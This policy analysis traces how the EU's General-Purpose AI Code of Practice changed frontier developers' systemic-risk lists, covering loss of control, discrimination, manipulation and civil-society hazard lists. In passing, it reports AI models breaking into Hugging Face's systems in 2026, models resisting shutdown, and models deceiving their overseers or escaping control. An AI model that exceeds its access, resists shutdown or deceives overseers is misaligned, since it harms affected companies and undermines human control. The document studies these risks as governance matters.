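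Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups could join the working groups, but the chairs were still planning separate workshops for them in March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). By then the drafters had made their most disputed change to the list. The developers' workshops gave them another opportunity to object, but do not prove that they had more influence.

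The drafters used their first draft to ask outsiders which risks to add to the main list and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

### Six risks become four

The table follows the list through the four versions. "Compulsory" means that every company that signed would have to assess the risk.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
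|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| CBRN weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
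| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | On a list for "potential consideration" | An example to use when looking for further risks |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | On a list of additional risks to consider | On a list for "potential consideration" | An example to use when looking for further risks |
| Search for further risks | Companies "may" identify them | Companies must consider the additional risks | Companies must select foreseeable risks that are specific to advanced capabilities | Companies must follow a set process to identify them |

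The Code's compulsory list shrank from six entries to five and then to four. None of the risks that participants proposed in answer to the drafters' question was added. But looking for other risks, which had been optional, became a requirement.

The first draft of the Code gave automated AI research its own entry in the list of systemic risks. The drafters worried that it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) instead included it as an example under "loss of human oversight". The drafters did not explain the change, but they wrote that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", which is probably the reason, since the ability to do AI research is a capability.

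The merger could affect what companies measure. The final Code requires a company to set risk levels for loss of control, but the company could arguably base them on deception or resistance to shutdown and set none for automated research, which the leading developers track separately. The final text mentions AI systems that create or improve other systems only as one possible cause of lost control. Faster research might also give governments too little time to respond while people still controlled every model, and the entry on loss of control would fit that case poorly.

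The clearest link between a submission and the text is the phrase "loss of control". The drafters replaced it with "loss of human oversight" in December 2024. They restored it in March 2025 because participants had told them the original label was clearer. They also expanded the description, which in the final version covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.

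The second draft still included discrimination, with examples such as automated decisions that illegally disadvantage large numbers of people. The drafters added that the entry did not cover deliberate misuse or limit lawful free expression. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to the optional list. The drafters explained that they had "sharpened" the compulsory list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, were better suited to some of the serious risks they had removed.

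The drafters attributed the return of "loss of control" to participants, but did not say that anyone had asked them to drop discrimination. Lawyers may have influenced that decision more than participants did. In the second draft, the AI Office noted that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for all companies, including those that do not sign, and that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead. That warning would have given the drafters good reason to stay close to the Act's definition.

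### Must a systemic risk come from an advanced capability?

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the European market, because of either the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

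The drafters interpret the rules to mean that a risk qualifies as systemic only if it comes from what the most advanced models can do. For example, if a model can find unknown flaws in a power company's software that weaker models would miss, that risk is specific to an advanced capability. The risk of a model ranking job applicants unfairly might not be, because a much older model could do the same.

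Rights groups had disliked the balance of the list from the beginning. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization, thought the first draft concentrated on "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" at the expense of harms already supported by evidence (CDT, 2024). The dispute became public after discrimination was removed from the compulsory list. The online magazine *Tech Policy Press* published an article by critics of the change, *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

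CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) is the most detailed legal argument against the drafters. CDT objected that they had created an extra test. The duties already apply only to the most advanced models, and the third draft would also require each risk to come from the capabilities that make a model that advanced. CDT argued that a model's reach should count as well. A bias in a model that thousands of companies build products on can do far more damage than the same bias in a model that few people use, even if neither model is especially capable.

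CDT found support elsewhere in the Act. Its introductory text names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. Developers must report serious incidents that violate fundamental rights, and the Commission can write its own rules if it thinks technical standards neglect those rights. CDT thought it strange that neglecting fundamental rights could disqualify a standard but not a code of practice.

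The drafters' reading fits the opening words of the definition better, since "specific to" must exclude some risks, and reach comes up later, as one way a risk can have a significant effect. But their conclusion follows less easily, because lawmakers who mentioned fundamental rights in the definition, and discrimination in the text that explains it, presumably expected some harms of this kind to qualify.

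CDT also made an argument based on the drafters' own definition, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were also more prejudiced against people who use it. If prejudice can grow with a model's size, at least one form of discrimination may be connected to advanced capabilities. This evidence covers only one dialect and one group of models, though, and would not bring every kind of bias into the definition.

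### Could other laws do the job?

The drafters' other reason was practical. They pointed to the EU's laws on data protection, online services and digital markets, and to the AI Act's rules for AI systems, which are products built with a model, such as software that sorts job applications.

CDT found gaps in each of these laws. The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they run a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", and does not require a fundamental rights assessment. Whether data protection law covers a model depends on the details of the case.

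The AI Act's rules for products also have a gap. Suppose a small firm uses a large model to sort customers' complaints, and the model treats complaints written in a certain dialect as less serious. The product might fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, and then the firm would have no duty to assess it for discrimination. Even if it had that duty, the firm could not retrain the model. The developer could, but the third draft would not have required it to look for the problem.

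This is a strong reply to the claim that other laws are enough, though it doesn't show that every biased product poses a systemic risk. Lawmakers could also fill the gap by extending the rules for products.

In April, sixteen organizations and researchers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, CDT's European office and The Future Society, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. In their letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they objected to treating fundamental rights and child sexual abuse material as optional. They wrote that the third draft had replaced a process of discovering risks with one that let companies select them.

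The letter also addressed the influence of companies' own frameworks. In notes on the third draft, the drafters had said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of framework that many companies already had. They cited frameworks from nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of these did little about human rights or child sexual abuse material. If the drafters took their list from the companies, it would probably have the same omissions.

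The drafters' notes are good evidence that developers influenced the Code through documents they had already published. Companies tracked weapons, cyberattacks and some aspects of loss of control before the Code existed, so most of the compulsory list was familiar to them, with manipulation the main exception.

Some of the people who had negotiated the AI Act also objected. On 25 March 2025, MLex reported on a letter to Virkkunen from representatives of both lawmaking bodies, including the European Parliament's lead negotiators and the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents national governments. According to 5Rights Foundation, they argued that effects on fundamental rights could make a risk systemic and that the definition needed no further narrowing. They could speak with some authority about what they had meant, but courts interpret the text that lawmakers passed, which a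 later letter cannot amend.

CDT and the April letter also appealed to international opinion. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias and privacy, so critics could say that the EU was departing from international opinion. That argument is weaker now that the 2026 edition has dropped both subjects. CDT also wrongly said that the third draft left out environmental risks altogether, when they were on the optional list.

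### Hugging Face's objection to loss of control

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, thought some of the compulsory risks did not belong on the list. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It argued that no company could prove it had taken proper care without a scientific consensus on how to study such a risk.

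Hugging Face was also worried about competition. It argued that a large, secretive developer could produce tests that seemed relevant to loss of control but were hard for outsiders to judge. Smaller companies and open projects would be unable to do the same because they depend on shared and well-established methods. In earlier comments on the first draft, Hugging Face had warned that work on speculative risks would take resources away from risks with better evidence, and asked the drafters to reconsider their whole approach.

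CDT and Hugging Face both complained that the list favored speculative dangers. CDT wanted the drafters to add proven harms, while Hugging Face doubted that companies could assess some of the speculative dangers. The drafters satisfied neither group, selecting risks by their connection to advanced capabilities, which a risk can have before anyone has seen the harm happen.

Later events have weakened the claim that loss of control is implausible. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to direct its models for long enough that they broke into Hugging Face's own systems and harmed the company, though nobody permanently lost control of them. The concern about small developers is harder to dismiss, because testing for loss of control still requires expertise and computing power that few of them have.

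### Four specified risks and a search for others

The chairs finished the Code in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, divides risk identification in two.

Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons and accidents, loss of control, cyber offense, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must define measurable levels based on what its models can do, including at least one level that the model being assessed has not reached. These requirements come close to making all four risks tracked hazards, and they give signatories a common set of headings.

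The Code makes companies' lists of risks more alike, but each company still decides how much risk is too much, and the levels they define may differ. In the second draft, the drafters wanted companies to use a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible. They removed this in the third draft because it conflicted with the freedom they had given companies to define levels in different ways. A common scale could have settled some of the disagreements about baselines among the Frontier Model Forum's members.

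Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of possibilities under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The Code includes examples that companies must draw on, including discrimination, child sexual abuse material, and risks to privacy, democratic processes and the environment. The drafters added public mental health and concentration of power after the third draft, and neither appears on the leading developers' lists of tracked hazards.

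When compiling the list, the company must consider research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and past incidents. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's panel of independent scientists, and bodies the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

The company then checks each possible risk against three requirements. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the European market, and be able to spread at scale as other businesses build on the model. Other features, such as how fast the harm happens and whether anyone can reverse it, count in favor of including a risk but are not required.

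Emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, is a matter of public mental health, so a company with a popular chatbot would have reason to put it on the initial list. It could easily have a significant effect in Europe, and it could spread if other firms used the same model in companion apps. It might develop slowly, which would count against it under the Frontier Model Forum's criteria but would not exclude it under the EU's.

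The difficult question would be whether dependence is specific to advanced capabilities. The company could argue that it isn't, because people also become attached to simple chatbots, or that it is, because a model that remembers years of conversation and responds more like a friend may create a stronger attachment. The company makes this judgment itself and has a financial reason to say no, since every systemic risk it identifies brings more work and might delay a release.

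If a developer judged a harm such as user dependence to be a systemic risk, it would have to describe how the harm could occur, test the model, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and decide in advance how much risk was acceptable. It could not release the model until it judged the risk acceptable. If a capability threshold did not suit the risk, the developer could instead set a limit on the share of dependent users. The drafters thus addressed a common reason for leaving such harms out of safety frameworks, which is that they are hard to express as capability thresholds.

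### How much did the critics win?

The third draft required companies to consider its optional risks only "as appropriate". Critics of that draft got part of what they wanted. Fundamental rights became one of the five types of risk that every signatory must consider, and the drafters added the ability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to their list of dangerous capabilities. The chairs said that the final chapter incorporated feedback from civil society, model developers and independent experts, but did not say whose feedback led to which change. However, these changes closely match the complaints in the spring letters.

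The critics lost on the main legal question. A risk still has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination stayed off the compulsory list. In a statement accompanying the final text, the chairs asked the Commission to clarify that it would enforce the duties only for risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

The final text also gives outsiders a smaller role in finding unfamiliar risks than the first draft did. The first draft required companies to do "significant amounts" of exploratory work to identify new risks, such as open-ended red-teaming by outside experts, academics and civil society groups. The final version requires open-ended testing only as part of studying a risk the company has already identified, and a tester studying cyberattacks is unlikely to discover that a model is harming its users' mental health. The requirement is still more than most companies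 had promised in their own frameworks.

The Code requires companies to use independent evaluators in most cases, but these evaluators test for the risks on the company's list. CDT had pointed out in March that they would not have to consider whether that list was complete, and the final rules on evaluations do not require them to.

Civil society groups have no guaranteed way to raise a risk with a company. Signatories may interview experts, survey users or consult communities, but these are examples, and a company can choose other methods. A group that wants to add a hazard would probably do better to persuade the AI Office, whose information companies must take into account.

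Companies also have to say whether outside parties influence their decisions to develop or release a model, and by what process. As with the similar promise at Seoul, a company could answer that outside parties have no influence. Publishing that answer might embarrass the company, but the Code requires it to give the full framework only to the AI Office.

### Who signed, and what they list

The Code is voluntary, so the drafters had to consider what companies would accept. The April letter expressed fear that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to reduce the Code's demands in return for signatures. Most leading developers signed in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the list of risks. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond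 the AI Act. Meta still has to assess systemic risks under the Act.

OpenAI signed the Code, and its Frontier Governance Framework names the Code's four specified risks and no others, though it sets no levels for manipulation. The document covers more risks than the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework, and the additional ones match the EU's list. This match is stronger evidence of outside influence than a resemblance between two voluntary frameworks would be, because OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal duties.

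It is much weaker evidence that the search for other risks works. Cohere, another signatory, covers discrimination and child sexual exploitation, but its framework dates from February 2025, five months before the final Code. A company might also identify a further risk in the safety report it must send to the AI Office before releasing a model, but the public may see only part of that report because the drafters dropped a general duty to publish such reports in March 2025.

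The AI Office is therefore in the best position to tell whether companies are taking the search seriously. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach their duties under the Act. It could ask a company why it decided that a risk such as discrimination or emotional dependence was not systemic. Whether it does will depend partly on staffing. The chairs wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that it was "nobody's job" there to watch for new developments at the frontier.

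The Code should make changes to companies' lists easier to trace. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year while a model is on the market, and record how and why they change them. The chairs also recommended revising the chapter about every two years, with input from independent experts, and allowing emergency updates in rare cases. On that schedule, the first regular revision would come in the summer of 2027. Until then, the AI Office can still alert companies to a new hazard, which they would have to consider when they next compile their lists.

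## Why has manipulation moved on and off the lists?

Leading developers have treated harmful manipulation less consistently than the other three risks that the EU's Code makes compulsory. OpenAI tracked a version of it, as "persuasion", from December 2023 until April 2025. The finished Code included it in July 2025, and Google DeepMind set a threshold for it in September. Because two similar companies made opposite changes within six months, manipulation is a useful test of whether outside pressure changes a developer's list.

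### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, dated 18 December 2023, described the hazard as convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. OpenAI was mainly concerned that a model could make strong persuasion almost free, when it usually takes a lot of human work, such as talking to voters one at a time.

OpenAI rated models' persuasiveness on a four-step scale. A Medium model was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. A High model was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not define, and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its rating was Medium or below after safeguards, so it could, in principle, have had to delay a launch because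 a model was too persuasive.

The second version, dated 15 April 2025, has no such scale. OpenAI wrote that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It pointed to its other work on the subject, including support for state bills in Florida and California on recording where AI-generated content comes from.

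The first reason is weak on its own, because a company can support a public remedy and also test its own models. Society has to prepare for pandemics too, and OpenAI promises in the same framework to contribute to that work, but it still tracks biological weapons.

The second reason is harder to judge, because OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails. Severity is a likely candidate. In 2023 the company defined a catastrophe as huge economic damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and in 2025 it raised the number of people to thousands. A foreign government that used a model to swing a close election would badly damage a democracy, but it might not kill anyone or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Persuasion could also fail the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since opinions usually change slowly and opponents can respond.

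The "net new" criterion is a less convincing reason to exclude manipulation. OpenAI's test is whether somebody could already achieve the same result at the same scale and cost, so AI manipulation could qualify even though propaganda is old. OpenAI was originally worried about cheap persuasion on a large scale.

A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision anonymously in Fortune (2025). He said that persuasion was difficult to test before release and less clear-cut than a danger like chemical weapons, and that OpenAI could reasonably deal with it through its terms of service. Another expert called the change a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming, and wondered, without offering evidence, whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues".

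Some of the old category survived under other headings. In 2023 it included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker information or access. In 2025 OpenAI placed social engineering under long-range autonomy and the deception of a model's overseers under "Undermining Safeguards", both of which are Research Categories. The company therefore kept studying models that deceive people to carry out an attack or escape control, but it stopped tracking models that could influence the public.

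By then, the EU's drafters had published three drafts of the Code, all of which would have required developers to track manipulation. OpenAI dropped the hazard from its voluntary framework despite the prospect of this legal duty.

### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

Google DeepMind announced its new manipulation threshold on 22 September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the addition "builds on and operationalizes research we've done" into how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

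The manipulation threshold is still in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, but Google calls it "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. Google now recommends stronger security for models that reach the threshold, to protect them from insiders and well-resourced criminals. The revision also added lower thresholds for less extreme harm from weapons and from misaligned models, but not for manipulation.

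Google accepts some of the arguments for leaving manipulation out, namely that the harm would happen relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. It uses them to justify avoiding very costly security measures, but under OpenAI's criteria the same arguments could exclude the hazard altogether. The companies may therefore disagree mainly about how certain and how sudden a danger must be to belong in a framework, and less about the danger itself.

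The definitions also differ. The table compares OpenAI's original category, Google's current one and the entry in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties.

| | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI's legal document, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them | Misuse of a model's powers of manipulation | Distorting people's behavior, for example through influence operations or election interference |
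| Threshold | High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | None published |
| Comparison | Human persuaders and human writing | A world without generative AI | Not stated |
| Consequence | No release until safeguards lower the rating to Medium | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before release, using a written safety argument | Mainly monitoring after release |

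OpenAI's old category could include honest persuasion, so a model that persuaded people with facts and good arguments would have scored as highly as one that lied. Google's category is narrower because it concerns manipulation and requires severe harm. But Google does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or a sum of money, so it has more room than OpenAI to count damage to an election as severe.

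### What the experiments measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* was the largest persuasion study available in 2025. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at UK AISI, Oxford and other institutions published it in July, about a week after the EU released the final Code. Its three experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the views of people a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group.

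Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An outsider who can retrain or instruct a fairly ordinary model might therefore make it considerably more persuasive, so a developer who tests only the standard version could underestimate the danger.

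The participants had agreed to have the conversations as part of a survey. Outside a study, many people would ignore a chatbot that brought up politics, or would hear from the other side the next day. A changed survey answer also falls far short of the severe harm that companies' frameworks require.

In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment it had designed to examine manipulation more directly. Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, a model that the researchers had explicitly steered, or a model without explicit steering. They then measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them. The researchers assessed both how successfully the model changed people and how often it used manipulative methods. A company needs both measurements because a model that often uses manipulative methods but fails calls for different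 safeguards from one that rarely uses them but usually succeeds.

Neither kind of experiment would have made OpenAI's 2023 scale easy to apply. A model that proved more persuasive than a skilled human debater would have passed the standard for Medium, which was an ordinary person, but the result would not show whether the model also met the standard for High, a "country-wide change agent". If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to decide that before releasing the model, and a High rating would have blocked the release until safeguards reduced the risk.

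### Law, evidence or the company's own research?

OpenAI's two documents are the clearest evidence that a legal duty can add a hazard to a list. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, thirteen months after it dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. The new document defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", which is very close to the Code's "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but did not put persuasion back in. New research cannot explain why OpenAI lists the hazard only in the document it wrote to comply with the law.

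But the law seems to have changed little beyond the heading. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation because of the subject's "nascency", although it published a detailed scale for persuasion in 2023. It also argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which involve many accounts and messages that a laboratory test cannot reproduce. But it is a weaker argument against testing at all, since Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive a model was without waiting for misuse.

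OpenAI describes the public document as a summary of the framework it maintains under the Code. The full version could include the measurable levels that the Code requires, but only OpenAI and the AI Office can check whether it does.

Google's case is more ambiguous. The timing fits a legal explanation, because the company signed the Code in the summer of 2025 and added manipulation within weeks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also uses the AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities". In the announcement, Flynn and colleagues wrote about people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" a model, which is almost exactly the wording the Code uses to describe loss of control. The framework cites documents from the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum as influences, but does not mention the Code.

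Google DeepMind's explanation, that the manipulation threshold grew out of its own research, is believable but incomplete. Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company published tests that covered persuasion and deception in March 2024, but the May 2024 and February 2025 versions of the company's framework had no manipulation threshold. The research probably made it easier to write one, but the legal duty better explains why the company did so in September 2025.

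New evidence from outside is the weakest of the three explanations. Every developer had access to the July 2025 study, but OpenAI did not restore persuasion to its voluntary framework. The study appeared too late to influence the wording of the Code, and Google had only two months to respond to it. Outside research may still have reassured Google that its concern was reasonable, but the company did not credit a particular study in anything it published.

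Developers can include manipulation without a legal duty to do so. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign the Code, but its framework also covers persuasion and manipulation.

### Where developers stood in late 2026

Anthropic's late-2025 policy had no manipulation threshold. In 2024 the company acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make a commitment. OpenAI was more willing to set a speculative threshold in 2023, and Google is more willing now.

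Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI signed the part of the Code that covers manipulation, so they must assess it for their most advanced models in Europe even if their own frameworks leave it out. Meta did not sign and has not accepted the Code's list as its way of assessing systemic risks. Google therefore stands out for including a manipulation threshold in the framework it applies to its models everywhere.

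OpenAI still handles persuasion through rules about how its products behave. The most important of these is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version includes honesty and human agency among its five main values and says that models should help users make their own decisions. A model that followed the Model Spec would be poorly suited to manipulation, but OpenAI admits that its current models do not fully follow it.

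OpenAI could restore the persuasion category when it finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) connects the rewrite to Astra's hacking abilities, so the immediate pressure on the company concerns a different hazard. If OpenAI still brought persuasion back and cited experiments by outside researchers, that would be much better evidence that outside research influences the company than anything that happened in 2025, because OpenAI's legal duties would not have changed.

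## What became of the wider risk lists proposed by civil society?

Two leading developers included manipulation in their frameworks, though OpenAI later dropped it. Civil society groups and researchers have proposed many other hazards, such as biased answers and emotional dependence on chatbots. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set no threshold for any of the other hazards listed in the table, although several led to product-safety tests or usage rules.

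| Hazard | Who pressed for it | Strongest result at the leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Partnership on AI | Product-safety tests, which developers now report less often |
| Job losses and environmental damage | Partnership on AI | Some published data, but no threshold, test or usage rule |
| Hate, privacy violations and other harmful answers | MLCommons | Product-safety tests |
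| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Thorn and All Tech Is Human | Usage rules and product-safety tests |
| Self-harm and emotional reliance | Clinicians, advocates and families | Product-safety tests, which OpenAI has made standard for new models |
| Concentration of power | Researchers | A rule for model behavior at Anthropic |

### Partnership on AI's 22 guidelines

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded Partnership on AI in 2016 as a non-profit where companies could work with universities, media organizations and civil society. In October 2023, two months before OpenAI's first safety framework, the partnership proposed a much broader approach in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). It has 22 guidelines for companies that train foundation models, the large models on which others build products.

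People from more than 40 institutions contributed. Partnership on AI names 15 members of the working group. Eight worked for companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Five came from research centers and non-profits such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, and two were Partnership on AI staff.

Their map of risks includes biological weapons and cyberattack alongside bias, disinformation, job losses, environmental damage, over-reliance on AI and the treatment of workers who label training data. One guideline for the most capable models is to measure and publish their environmental effects, and another is to do the same for severe labor-market effects the developer expects.

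A duty to measure and publish is much weaker than the duties attached to a capability threshold. A developer could forecast that its next model would eliminate a million jobs, release it the same day and still follow the labor guideline. The guidance does advise companies to define when they should not release a model, but it lets them choose the criteria.

After public comment, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) added advice for companies that adapt, host or build on models, especially open ones. To check what developers publish about the effects of their models, researchers for Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents and web pages covering 13 providers. They found that the public had more information than ever about how people use AI and which jobs it might affect, but could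 not tell how common most harms were. Providers measured environmental effects in different ways and had published no research on the abuse of workers.

Other studies are less encouraging. Developers' average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, although the index had also added new questions and companies. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued alongside their models with 183 later evaluations, and found that developers' reporting on bias and the environment was often superficial and had declined. Interviews with developers suggested that this is because companies often give such disclosures low priority unless they help a product gain users or satisfy a regulator. The 2023 guidance offered companies neither incentive, so it is unsurprising that they have followed it unevenly.

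### Twelve hazards in one benchmark

MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes people from universities and from large and small companies, turned a list of hazards into a test called AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that a working group chose the hazards by consensus. Anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers, and employees of NVIDIA, Meta and Google had leading roles. Contributors also came from SaferAI and from a mental health laboratory at Stanford.

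The group chose twelve hazards:

- **Physical:** violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** other crime, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- **Dependent on context:** sexual content, and specialized advice on health, money, law or elections.

Weapons are the clearest overlap with developers' tracked hazards. Hacking appears only as an example of non-violent crime.

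The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. The prompts imitate users with harmful or self-destructive aims. Some of these users ask directly, and others try simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. A group of AI models classifies each answer as breaking the rules or not.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that most grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, which combines the results of two small open models that did well on the test. If the reference system gave 240 bad answers, a chatbot with between 120 and 360 would earn "Good", one with fewer than 120 would earn "Very Good", and one with more than 720 would earn "Poor". "Excellent" has a fixed standard: fewer than 0.1% of answers can be bad, which means fewer than 12. None of the 15 systems on MLCommons' English list met it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet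 earned "Very Good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o earned "Good", but both models date from 2024 and are long out of date.

MLCommons ran these tests itself, so a model's place on the list does not show that its developer uses the benchmark. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of ability, while results on responsible AI benchmarks remain sparse.

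The clearest sign of adoption is Meta's Llama Guard, a model that other developers can use to block harmful answers. According to Meta's documentation, the third version's categories are based on MLCommons' list. Its rule on self-harm also uses MLCommons' wording, covering answers that "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. Because Meta's staff helped develop MLCommons' benchmark, some of the ideas may have come from the company. Developers who build on Meta's models can also choose not to use Llama Guard.

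AILuminate's design leaves out some of the harms that most concern civil society. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so it cannot detect a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. MLCommons excluded bias because testing for it requires more context or repeated conversations. The rule on specialized advice checks for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so a chatbot can give wrong tax advice and still pass if it tells the user to consult an accountant.

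MLCommons has also drafted a test of how well models resist jailbreaks. Stanford HAI reports that every model tested became less safe under attack. MLCommons mostly tested openly available models and withheld their names because the test was unfinished, so the results put little pressure on any particular company.

### Protecting children from AI-generated abuse

Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, obtained a public promise from named companies, which neither Partnership on AI nor MLCommons had done. In April 2024 it published a set of principles with All Tech Is Human, an organization that promotes responsible technology. Thorn (2024) named nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) also included Amazon. By March 2025 the image-generation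 company Invoke had joined, bringing the total to eleven companies, none of which was xAI (Thorn, 2025).

The companies promised to prevent people from using their models to create or spread child sexual abuse material, and to consider this risk when they develop, release and maintain models. Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025) lists more specific duties, such as keeping the companies' services from spreading harmful tools and investing in research. The companies also agreed to report regularly on their progress. Thorn's report was the first annual report for eight of them, including all the leading developers that signed. It covers the year to April 2025, and Thorn announced it that October.

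OpenAI has usage rules and product-safety tests for sexual content involving minors. In October 2025, it reported that an updated ChatGPT model followed those rules in 95.9% of test cases, up from 90.6% for the August version. The test cases do not represent ordinary use, so these figures do not show how often such requests succeed in practice.

Partnership on AI found that companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, while the extent of other misuse remains unknown. Thorn's campaign may have contributed to this difference, but American law already required online services to report such material when they found it.

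A flat prohibition would suit this hazard better than a capability threshold. A single image can be a crime and can harm a real child, so no amount is acceptable, and many older models can already produce such images. A developer could still promise to withhold an image generator until it reliably refused requests for them. That promise would require testing the safeguards but not measuring image quality.

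### Emotional reliance and self-harm

Outside pressure is easiest to see in the tests OpenAI introduced in 2025. The company had long tested its models' answers about suicide and self-harm. In August, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was also working on emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, and on other mental health emergencies.

In *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, rated as harmful more than half of ChatGPT's answers to 1,200 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. In late August that year, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death.

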